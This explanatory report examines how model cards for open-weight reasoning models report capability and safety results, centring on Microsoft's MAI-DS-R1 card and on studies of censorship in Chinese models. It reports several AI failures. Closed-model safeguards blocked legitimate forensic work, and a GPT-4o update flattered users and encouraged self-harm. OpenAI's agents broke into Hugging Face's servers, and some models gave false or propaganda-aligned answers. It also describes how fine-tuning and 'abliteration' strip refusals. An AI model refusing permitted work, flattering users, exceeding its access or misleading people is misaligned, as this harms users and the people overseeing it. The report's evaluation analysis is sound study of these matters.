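# Safety and Capability Results in the Model Cards of Open-Weight Reasoning Models

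## Open weights, model cards and benchmark tables

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Developers usually publish such a model with a document called a model card. Most of the numbers in a typical card are scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but some developers add results on political questions or harmful requests. Readers need to know what the developer released and how the tester arrived at the score to interpret either kind of result.

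### What an open-weight release contains

A language model produces text by running the preceding words through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's predictions fit its training text. Further rounds adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, reasons at length and refuses certain requests. The same files therefore contain both the model's refusals and its knowledge of chemistry, and anyone who can edit those files can change both.

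Most developers publish on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, a release there consists of the weight files, a model card, a licence and metadata, such as the name of the older model the developer started from. Many developers also upload compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware.

The release usually lacks the training data and training code, so "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to include its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Someone who has only the weights can run and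 alter the model but cannot trace how it was made. A model's licence can also fail to meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Meta's Llama models as an example because Meta attaches restrictive conditions to them.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some companies also let customers train a closed model further without giving them the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places release options on a scale from models that no outsider can access to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. For safety, the important step on this scale is making the weights downloadable, because until then the company can still screen requests, close accounts and replace the model.

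### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, when most of them worked at Google. Researchers had by then shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, but only after the products were in use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish such facts at release, in a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

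"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly asks developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. It demonstrates this on a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The paper also asks developers to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large, and to state in the card if they could not determine this. It acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy rely on "the integrity of the creator(s)", so it also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing.

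Mitchell later took the idea to Hugging Face, where a model card is the README file on a model's page, with a block of machine-readable metadata at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists what the card "should describe", including limitations, biases and evaluation results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026), a study of 500 cards, describes the sections on bias, risks and limitations as optional and often underdeveloped. That is right about practice, but Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* does not label its "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section "[optional]". It gives that label to the "Societal Impact Assessment", where a developer would report actual safety tests. The template's examples of such tests include child safety, intimate imagery and violence, but not cyberattacks or biological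 weapons. In Hugging Face's user studies, people considered the section on bias, risks and limitations the hardest to write.

Technical reports and system cards overlap with model cards. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developers built and tested the model, and a short model card may refer to it for most of the detail. A system card, the usual format for closed models, covers the whole product as the company operates it, including its filters and monitoring. The terms are used loosely, and *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) groups the system card for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 with the model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Safety results missing from an open-weight model's card may be in its technical report, so a reader needs to check both before concluding that there are none.

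### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking the answers. The tester runs the model on every task, extracts the final answer from the output and marks it. The tester can compare a mathematics answer with an answer key, run a program against prepared checks, or ask a person or another language model to grade an essay-like answer. If the model gets *k* of *n* tasks right, its score is *k*/*n*, usually given as a percentage.

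A benchmark score depends on how the test was run. For example, Hugging Face's documentation lists a score of 64.59 for the model Yi-34B on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the note "25-shot". This means that the tester put 25 solved examples before each question. The same weights could well score differently with no examples. For reasoning models, the tester also decides how long the model may think, whether it may use tools such as a code interpreter, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently on each attempt. Its average score is 50%, but its expected score is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, if the tester counts a problem as solved when any of four attempts succeeds. Both figures are correct, so a table of scores is of little use unless it states the counting rule.

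Chance matters too. Treating the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score *p* is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 76% on 200 questions that comes to 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way. If a second model scores 80% on the same test, the two totals alone do not establish that it is better. (A comparison question by question can be more precise, but it needs the individual answers, and a table of totals does not contain them.)

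Benchmark tables usually have a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, with the new model beside other models used as comparators. The developer chooses the comparators and may copy their scores from other companies' publications instead of running the tests again, so it is worth checking whether all the columns come from the same test conditions and whether an obvious rival is missing. It is also worth checking whether higher or lower scores are better, because a table is easy to misread if it mixes measures where higher is better, such as mathematics scores, with measures where lower is better, such as the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

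### Four kinds of result

A capability result is a score for how well a model does tasks such as mathematics, coding or answering factual questions.

Responsiveness is the share of questions on blocked topics that a model answers, whether or not the answers are accurate. Blocked topics are subjects, usually political, on which a developer has trained a model to refuse, evade or repeat an official line. Microsoft's 2025 model card for MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Microsoft trained further, includes responsiveness results.

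Testers commonly measure refusal of harmful requests by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the model produces the harmful content. Careful testers also count refusals of harmless requests, called over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, if it did not refuse.

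A model can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that answered every question would have perfect responsiveness and the worst possible attack success rate. A model might also know a great deal about pathogens but refuse every question about them, which would give it a good refusal result and a worrying dangerous-capability result. With a closed model, the company can rely on the refusals and its own filters, but the model's knowledge matters much more once the weights are public.

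### Why safety results mean something different for open weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone running a private copy of a released model can switch off many of its safeguards, because these are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Refusals built into the model itself are only slightly harder to remove. Further training on suitable examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo them, and another technique, "abliteration", alters the model so that it stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

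Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits it to well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and the purpose is ordinary.

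A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues contrast two cases at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Checks before release are therefore valuable. The Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI staff co-wrote.

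A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use copies that run elsewhere. Anthropic found that users of its closed model, Claude, had done work that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

An attack success rate on an open-weight model's card therefore describes the model as its developer released it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the greatest capabilities a well-resourced group could get from the model by fine-tuning it, and should set lower limits for dangerous capabilities than for a closed model. People also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, though, and customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes override its safeguards.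 In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA say that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as its openness. With open weights, the organisation that runs the model may have to supply those safeguards itself.

### The case for openness

Open weights have considerable benefits, including several for safety. Some research into the internal workings of models requires the weights, and outsiders can test a model far more thoroughly when they have its weights than when they can only send it questions. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so without open weights most universities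 and small companies would have to rent access. Open weights also let a hospital use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, or a small language community adapt a model when no large company would do so for it.

Open-weight models are also useful to defenders against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to reverse-engineer the attack. The safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude, misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

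The industry made its case the same month in a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatory companies on the day of publication. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They concede "real and distinct risks", namely that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Their support is unsurprising, since many of them sell the chips, computing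 services or software on which open models run. The letter gives no measurements to support its arguments. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but omit the condition about capability. That condition makes test results relevant, because nobody can tell whether a given model meets it without a dangerous-capability test. The gap between open and closed models is less reassuring than it once was, since the same report, from February 2026, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind. Openness allows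 more people to run such tests, but the report adds that this does not guarantee that anyone will find the flaws.

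## A worked example: Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 card

Microsoft's card for MAI-DS-R1 is a useful example because it covers capability, responsiveness and harmful requests, and compares the model with both the original R1 and R1 1776, another model derived from it. DeepSeek (2025) published R1 on 20 January under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell it. R1 refused many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the official line. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained the model further to stop this and released the result as R1 1776 on 18 February, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. GitHub (2025) announced Microsoft's version on 17 April.

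### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity's *R1 1776* card is a few short paragraphs long. It describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, which human annotators and language-model judges used to measure how likely a model was to evade a question or sanitise the answer. The scores appear only in two chart images. The card does not explain the method, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a detector, which picked out 40,000 user prompts for training. Perplexity did not disclose where it got the answers.

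The DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive queries and R1 1776 none. DeepSeek-V3 censored roughly 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, o3-mini 1% and GPT-4o none. R1 and R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of each other on three capability benchmarks, and about a point apart, at around 80%, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* includes a table of results for a smaller model. Its censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell only from 65.2 to 65.05.

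Neither card reports results on harmful requests. The cards show that R1 1776 would discuss Tiananmen Square, but not whether the same training had made it more likely to write a scam.

The political result also depended on whether the weights were compressed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter version at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits. The compressed copy refused ten clusters of topics that the full-precision copy did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running a compressed version, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

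### How Microsoft trained and tested its version

Microsoft trained R1 on about 350,000 examples covering blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusal from Tulu 3, a public training set. According to the company's announcement by Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, they made the larger set by collecting keywords, turning each into several questions, translating the questions, and having R1 and Microsoft's internal models write the reasoning and answers.

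The card on Hugging Face describes three evaluations but, like Perplexity's, shows the results as images. Its text gives only one score, in the summary. The full results appear as text in the version for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. These are the capability scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | whether one statement follows from another | 68.6 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
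| ARC Challenge | school science | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 86.4 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| MMLU, all | exam questions in many subjects | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| MMLU, humanities | | 79.4 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences | | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MMLU, STEM | | 86.7 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| MMLU, other | | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
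| PIQA | physical common sense | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| WinoGrande | working out what a word refers to | 84.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 95.3 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 83.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| MGSM, English | school mathematics | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MGSM, Chinese | the same problems, translated | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
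| HumanEval | short programs | 86.6 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 53.1 | 48.4 | 63.2 |
| LCB completion | finishing a partial program | 26.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 |
| LCB generation | writing a program | 70.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | short programs | 89.7 | 87.4 | 91.1 |

MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1 on 14 of the 21 rows, lower on five and the same on two. Most of the differences are tiny. On HumanEval, for example, the models differ by one problem out of 164. Microsoft's summary that its model performs "on par" with R1 is fair for most of the table, but it leaves out the largest change, a code-completion score that more than doubled. Microsoft doesn't explain this increase in the card, and it is an odd result of training on political questions and refusals. It may have more to do with format than with programming. Microsoft capped answers on LiveCodeBench at 8,000 tokens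 (a token is a word or part of one), and a model that reasons more briefly would hit that cap less often.

R1 1776's drop in Chinese mathematics, from 88.0% to 79.6%, is more troubling for Perplexity, because Perplexity claims in its model card that the training had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". The drop of 8.4 points exceeds the 95% margin of error for the difference, which is about 6.4 points with MGSM's 250 problems per language. None of Perplexity's four published benchmarks tests mathematics in Chinese.

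### The blocked-topic result

Microsoft tested R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 blocks. R1 answered 30.7% of the prompts, R1 1776 answered 99.1% and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%. An internal Microsoft language model graded the responses for relevance from 0 to 4. The average "satisfaction" scores were 1.68 for R1, 2.76 for R1 1776 and 3.62 for MAI-DS-R1. These results don't show whether answering more of these prompts makes a model safer.

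In the summary of both versions of the card, Microsoft writes that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples". The company must have meant "unblocked", since Hassan and colleagues write that the model responds to 99.3% of the prompts. In their announcement, they report an improvement over R1 of "2.2x" for responses and 2.1 times for satisfaction, but they mistakenly calculated the two figures differently. The first is the increase divided by R1's score, and the second is the ratio of the two models' scores. As a ratio, the improvement in responses is 99.3/30.7, or 3.2 times.

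The definitions are also hard to reconcile with the numbers. Microsoft defines the percentage as the share of previously blocked prompts that a model now answers, which should give R1 itself a score of zero. Its 30.7% suggests that Microsoft chose prompts by topic without checking that R1 refused each one, or that R1 refuses some of them inconsistently. It is also unclear from the card whether the satisfaction score averages all 3,300 prompts or only the answered ones. If it covers all of them, the prompts R1 answered could contribute at most 0.307 × 4 = 1.23 of its 1.68 points. At least 0.45 would have to come from responses that Microsoft counted as blocked, perhaps because the judge gave some credit to an official line that stayed on the subject. If it covers only answered prompts, the answers R1 did give were poor.

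Hassan and colleagues attribute R1 1776's lower satisfaction to templated replies that are factual but sometimes less relevant. They may be right, but Microsoft's internal models also helped write the answers used to train MAI-DS-R1, so a judge from the same family might score MAI-DS-R1 higher because its style is familiar.

MAI-DS-R1's 99.3% response rate leaves about 23 prompts unanswered, compared with about 30 for R1 1776. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.145 percentage points for the 99.3% figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the 95% margin as 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.28 points here. The 0.2-point difference between the two models could easily be chance, so Microsoft is right to describe them as matching.

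That margin assumes 3,300 independent prompts, but the test may consist of about 300 questions in 11 languages each. The training questions were translated, but Microsoft does not say whether the test questions were. A model that refuses a question in Spanish will probably refuse it in Italian too, so a translation adds less information than a new question would. If each question appears in *m* languages and results on its translations have correlation *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With *m* = 11, the factor is 1 if the results are uncorrelated and 3.3 if they always match, which puts the margin between 0.28 and 0.94 points. Miller measured a factor of 1.88 for Anthropic models on MGSM, which would give a margin of 0.53 points here.

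Failures can also cluster by language, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) lists languages among the clusters that an analyst may need to allow for. If all 23 unanswered prompts were in one language, MAI-DS-R1 would have answered only about 92% of the prompts in that language. Microsoft had the data to check this, but its card does not break the blocked-topic results down by language. Instead, Microsoft guesses in the card that performance is "likely strongest in English and Chinese".

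### The harmful-request result

For harmful requests Microsoft used 320 prompts from a public benchmark that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024). Standard requests ask for something harmful directly, contextual ones add background material, and copyright ones ask for protected text. A publicly available classifier, which Microsoft does not name, judged the final answers and the written-out thinking separately. These are the attack success rates for the answers, in per cent, so lower is safer:

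| Category | Requests | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By form* | | | | |
| Standard | 159 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 12.6 |
| Contextual | 81 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 32.1 |
| Copyright | 80 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 26.3 |
| *By subject* | | | | |
| Copyright | 80 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 26.3 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 50.0 | 64.8 | 31.5 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 1.9 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 38.5 |
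| Chemical and biological | 42 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| General harm | 18 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| **All ("micro")** | **320** | **44.1** | **48.1** | **20.9** |

Microsoft did not publish the number of requests per category. The counts above are whole numbers that reproduce its rates and add up to 320. They are roughly four-fifths of the category sizes that *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) lists for the full text benchmark. The card's text mentions eight subject categories but names only seven, the same number as HarmBench.

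The counts help with a more important ambiguity. Microsoft defines the "micro" rate as "the total average of attack success rate over all categories". Read literally, that is the average of the category rates, (1/*C*)Σ*r*, where *C* is the number of categories and *r* the rate in each. In machine learning, though, "micro" normally means pooling all the requests, Σ*nr*/Σ*n*, so that a category with more requests (*n*) counts for more. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

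| | Category A (90 requests) | Category B (10 requests) | Pooled rate | Average of category rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| Model Y | 20% | 30% | 21% | 25% |

Model X looks slightly safer on the pooled rate but far more dangerous on the average. For MAI-DS-R1, the counts show 67 harmful answers out of 320, or 20.9%, so Microsoft pooled the requests. Averaging the rates for the three forms would have given 23.7%, and averaging the rates for the seven subjects would have given 17.7%.

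With 320 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 points at a true rate of 10%, 5.5 points at 50%, and 4.5 points for MAI-DS-R1's 20.9%, so the drop from R1's 44.1% is much too large to be chance. The four-point rise from R1 to R1 1776 is harder to judge. Its margin would be 7.7 points if the two sets of results were independent, but they aren't, because both models answered the same requests. By Miller's formula for paired results, the rise would be significant at the usual 95% level if the correlation between the two models' results were above roughly 0.7. A correlation that high is possible for two versions of one model, but it can't be calculated because Microsoft published only totals. The card therefore doesn't show whether Perplexity's training made R1 more willing to help with harmful requests.

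MAI-DS-R1 gave 74 fewer harmful answers than R1, and 39 of those 74 came from refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. In one example from the announcement, R1 and R1 1776 print the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man" and MAI-DS-R1 declines. Most people who read "harm mitigation" probably think of weapons or fraud, though copyright matters to companies that deploy a model. Without the copyright requests, the rate of harmful answers is 33.8% for R1 and 19.2% for MAI-DS-R1, a reduction of 43%. Hassan and colleagues' claim that the rate fell by more than half is therefore correct for the full set but not for the remaining requests.

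MAI-DS-R1's weakest category is cybercrime, where it complied with 20 of 52 requests, compared with 27 for R1. Its thinking text did worse in this category than R1 1776's, at 30.8% against 21.2%. Some other categories are too small to say much about. MAI-DS-R1 gave no harmful answers to the 21 harassment requests, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a model with a true rate of 13% would still produce none in 21 about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, and every category in the table is smaller than that.

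Over the whole set, the classifier found harmful content in the thinking text of 39.4% of R1's responses, 32.5% of R1 1776's and 13.4% of MAI-DS-R1's. But the Azure table also has an unexplained row for "parse errors", which lists 26 for R1's thinking text, 67 for R1 1776's and none for MAI-DS-R1's. If each error is one unreadable response out of the 320, Microsoft apparently kept those responses in the total and counted them as either harmful or harmless. R1 1776's true rate could then be anywhere from 11.6% to 53.4%, and the lower end is below MAI-DS-R1's rate. This problem affects the answers less, since they had 4, 20 and no errors respectively.

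### Two versions of one card

The Azure and Hugging Face versions of the card report the same tests under different names. Azure's "Censorship Test Set", "Safety Test Set" and "% Uncensored" score become the "Blocking Test Set", "Harm Mitigation Test Set" and "% Responses" on Hugging Face. The change is incomplete, since on Hugging Face Microsoft still claims better results on "relevant safety benchmarks" and lists "CCP-aligned restrictions" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) among the things the training was meant to reduce. The word "censorship" does not appear in the Hugging Face card, and the only score that software could collect from its text is the mistaken "blocked 99.3%".

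The Azure version also describes a filter that screens prompts and answers by default on Microsoft's service. People who download the weights do not get that filter. DeepSeek makes a similar distinction in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where it rates the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher once its "risk control system" is added.

In December 2025 Microsoft added a third document, a summary of the training data. In it Microsoft (2025) states that text "is not part of the training data", then lists the 460,000 text examples under "other". The last provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, stopped serving the model the same month, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Anyone who wants to fill the gaps in the card may now have to run the 671-billion-parameter model themselves.

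### Questions the card does not answer

- Did Microsoft test the full-precision weights or the compressed version it also released? Rager and colleagues' result for R1 1776 shows that this can change the answers completely.
- Did any of the 3,300 test prompts, or close paraphrases of them, also appear among the 350,000 training examples?
- Are the answers on blocked topics true? The satisfaction score measures relevance only.
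- How often does MAI-DS-R1 refuse harmless requests, after training on 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and refusal?
- Which classifier judged the harmful requests, and how often is it wrong? Asked how to steal cars, MAI-DS-R1 declined and then described the weaknesses of older models, and a classifier could reasonably mark that either way.
- Did Microsoft try to trick the model? It reports an "attack success rate" but describes no attack, so the figures may cover only plain requests.
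- In which languages did it send the harmful requests?
- What system prompt and sampling settings did it use, and did it run each safety prompt more than once?
- How much could the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon if it did not refuse?
- How much of the refusal training survives when someone else trains the weights further, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's?

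## Answering politically blocked topics

MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of Microsoft's blocked-topic prompts, but a responsiveness score counts an answer as a success even if it misses the question, gets the facts wrong or gives only one side's view. Researchers who have examined the content of answers from both American and Chinese models have found that models that rarely refuse can still give misleading answers.

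### Four ways to judge an answer

A tester can check whether the model answered and whether the answer was relevant, accurate and balanced. Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and none would discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that one Chinese model did answer a question about Liu, but described him as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. That answer addresses the question but is completely false, and a responsiveness score would still rank it above a refusal. Semafor reports a less absurd case, in which a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed.

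Suppose an investor asks a model how a crisis over Taiwan would affect the shares of Nvidia, which depends on Taiwanese factories for its chips. The model might reply that Taiwan has always been part of China and that Beijing is committed to peaceful reunification. A test that checks only for refusals would count this as an answer, although it never mentions the shares. If the model predicted that the shares would fall because chip shipments would stop, its answer would be relevant, but it could still be unbalanced if the model blamed the whole crisis on Taipei.

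An answer can also mislead without saying anything false. A model could write that the Chinese government ended the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 and that the economy later grew quickly. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out that the army killed large numbers of civilians.

Balance matters most where people disagree about values or predictions, such as what Taiwan's status should be. A model that gave Beijing's denial of the Uyghur camps the same weight as the evidence that they existed would seem balanced but be wrong. This makes balance the hardest of the four to score, and developers tend to claim more than they test. Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but tested it only for evasive or sanitised answers.

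### Refusals and false answers in Chinese models

Pan and Xu measured refusal and accuracy separately. They asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and in most cases repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that Beijing had blocked individually. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

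When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8%. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate responses, meaning those that failed to convey the key facts, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of the inaccurate responses disputed the question. One model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, then recommended obeying the law.

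These figures show how much a responsiveness score can overstate a model's performance. BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate was only about 8%, far below its refusal rate, so Pan and Xu cannot have counted refusals as inaccurate. DeepSeek's responsiveness on their questions was therefore about 64%. If its 22% inaccuracy rate is a share of all responses, only 64 − 22 = 42% of the questions got an answer that wasn't completely inaccurate. If it is a share of the answers, the figure is 64 × 0.78, or 50%. Both estimates are approximate because the accuracy grading agreed with human judgement only 83% of the time.

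Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than government rules. The gap in refusals between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, where Chinese models should also have done badly if they were weaker or made for different customers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the language of the question should have mattered most. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one that predated China's 2023 rules on generative AI, although its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that the rules caused the refusals.

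Refusal rates for DeepSeek's models vary widely between tests. R1 answered only 30.7% of Microsoft's prompts, while *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek responded to the vast majority of politically sensitive prompts, though its answers often left out evaluative language and references to institutions, and sometimes amplified official terms. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that R1 censors and other models answer. Such a set is good for studying what triggers a refusal, but R1's refusal rate on it would be close to 100% because the prompts were selected that way. A responsiveness score therefore means little unless the developer explains how it chose the prompts.

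Censorship can also affect questions that nobody would put in such a test. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, cites research that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

### CAISI's measure of official narratives

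The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how often a model repeats the Chinese government's claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 12% of its Chinese responses and 5% of its English ones. The American models did so in 2% to 3% of responses, so DeepSeek V3.1's English rate was only about twice theirs.

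CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the percentage of a question's party talking points that the model's answer agrees with, averaged over all test questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so these scores are not comparable with the September ones.

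Taken literally, this definition should give a model a score of zero on any question it refuses, because a refusal repeats no talking points. A model that refused everything would then look free of censorship, whereas a responsiveness score would count each refusal against it. The measure also doesn't count the claims of other governments, so a model that repeated Washington's official line on every subject could get a perfect score. CAISI's role is partly competitive. In its September announcement, the US commerce secretary said the report showed that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside either government to repeat the test.

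### Can censorship pass to another model?

Companies often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. If the teacher is Chinese, the student might learn its censorship along with its skills. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested this in 2026 by distilling financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment in *Show HN*, which he posted on the forum Hacker News as cgorlla.

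CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, which both involved mass famine under communist rule. Four language models from different companies scored the responses from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. CTGT then measured the gap between the two scores in each pair. A model that avoids every grim historical subject would have a gap near zero, so the gap isolates reluctance or slant that is specific to China.

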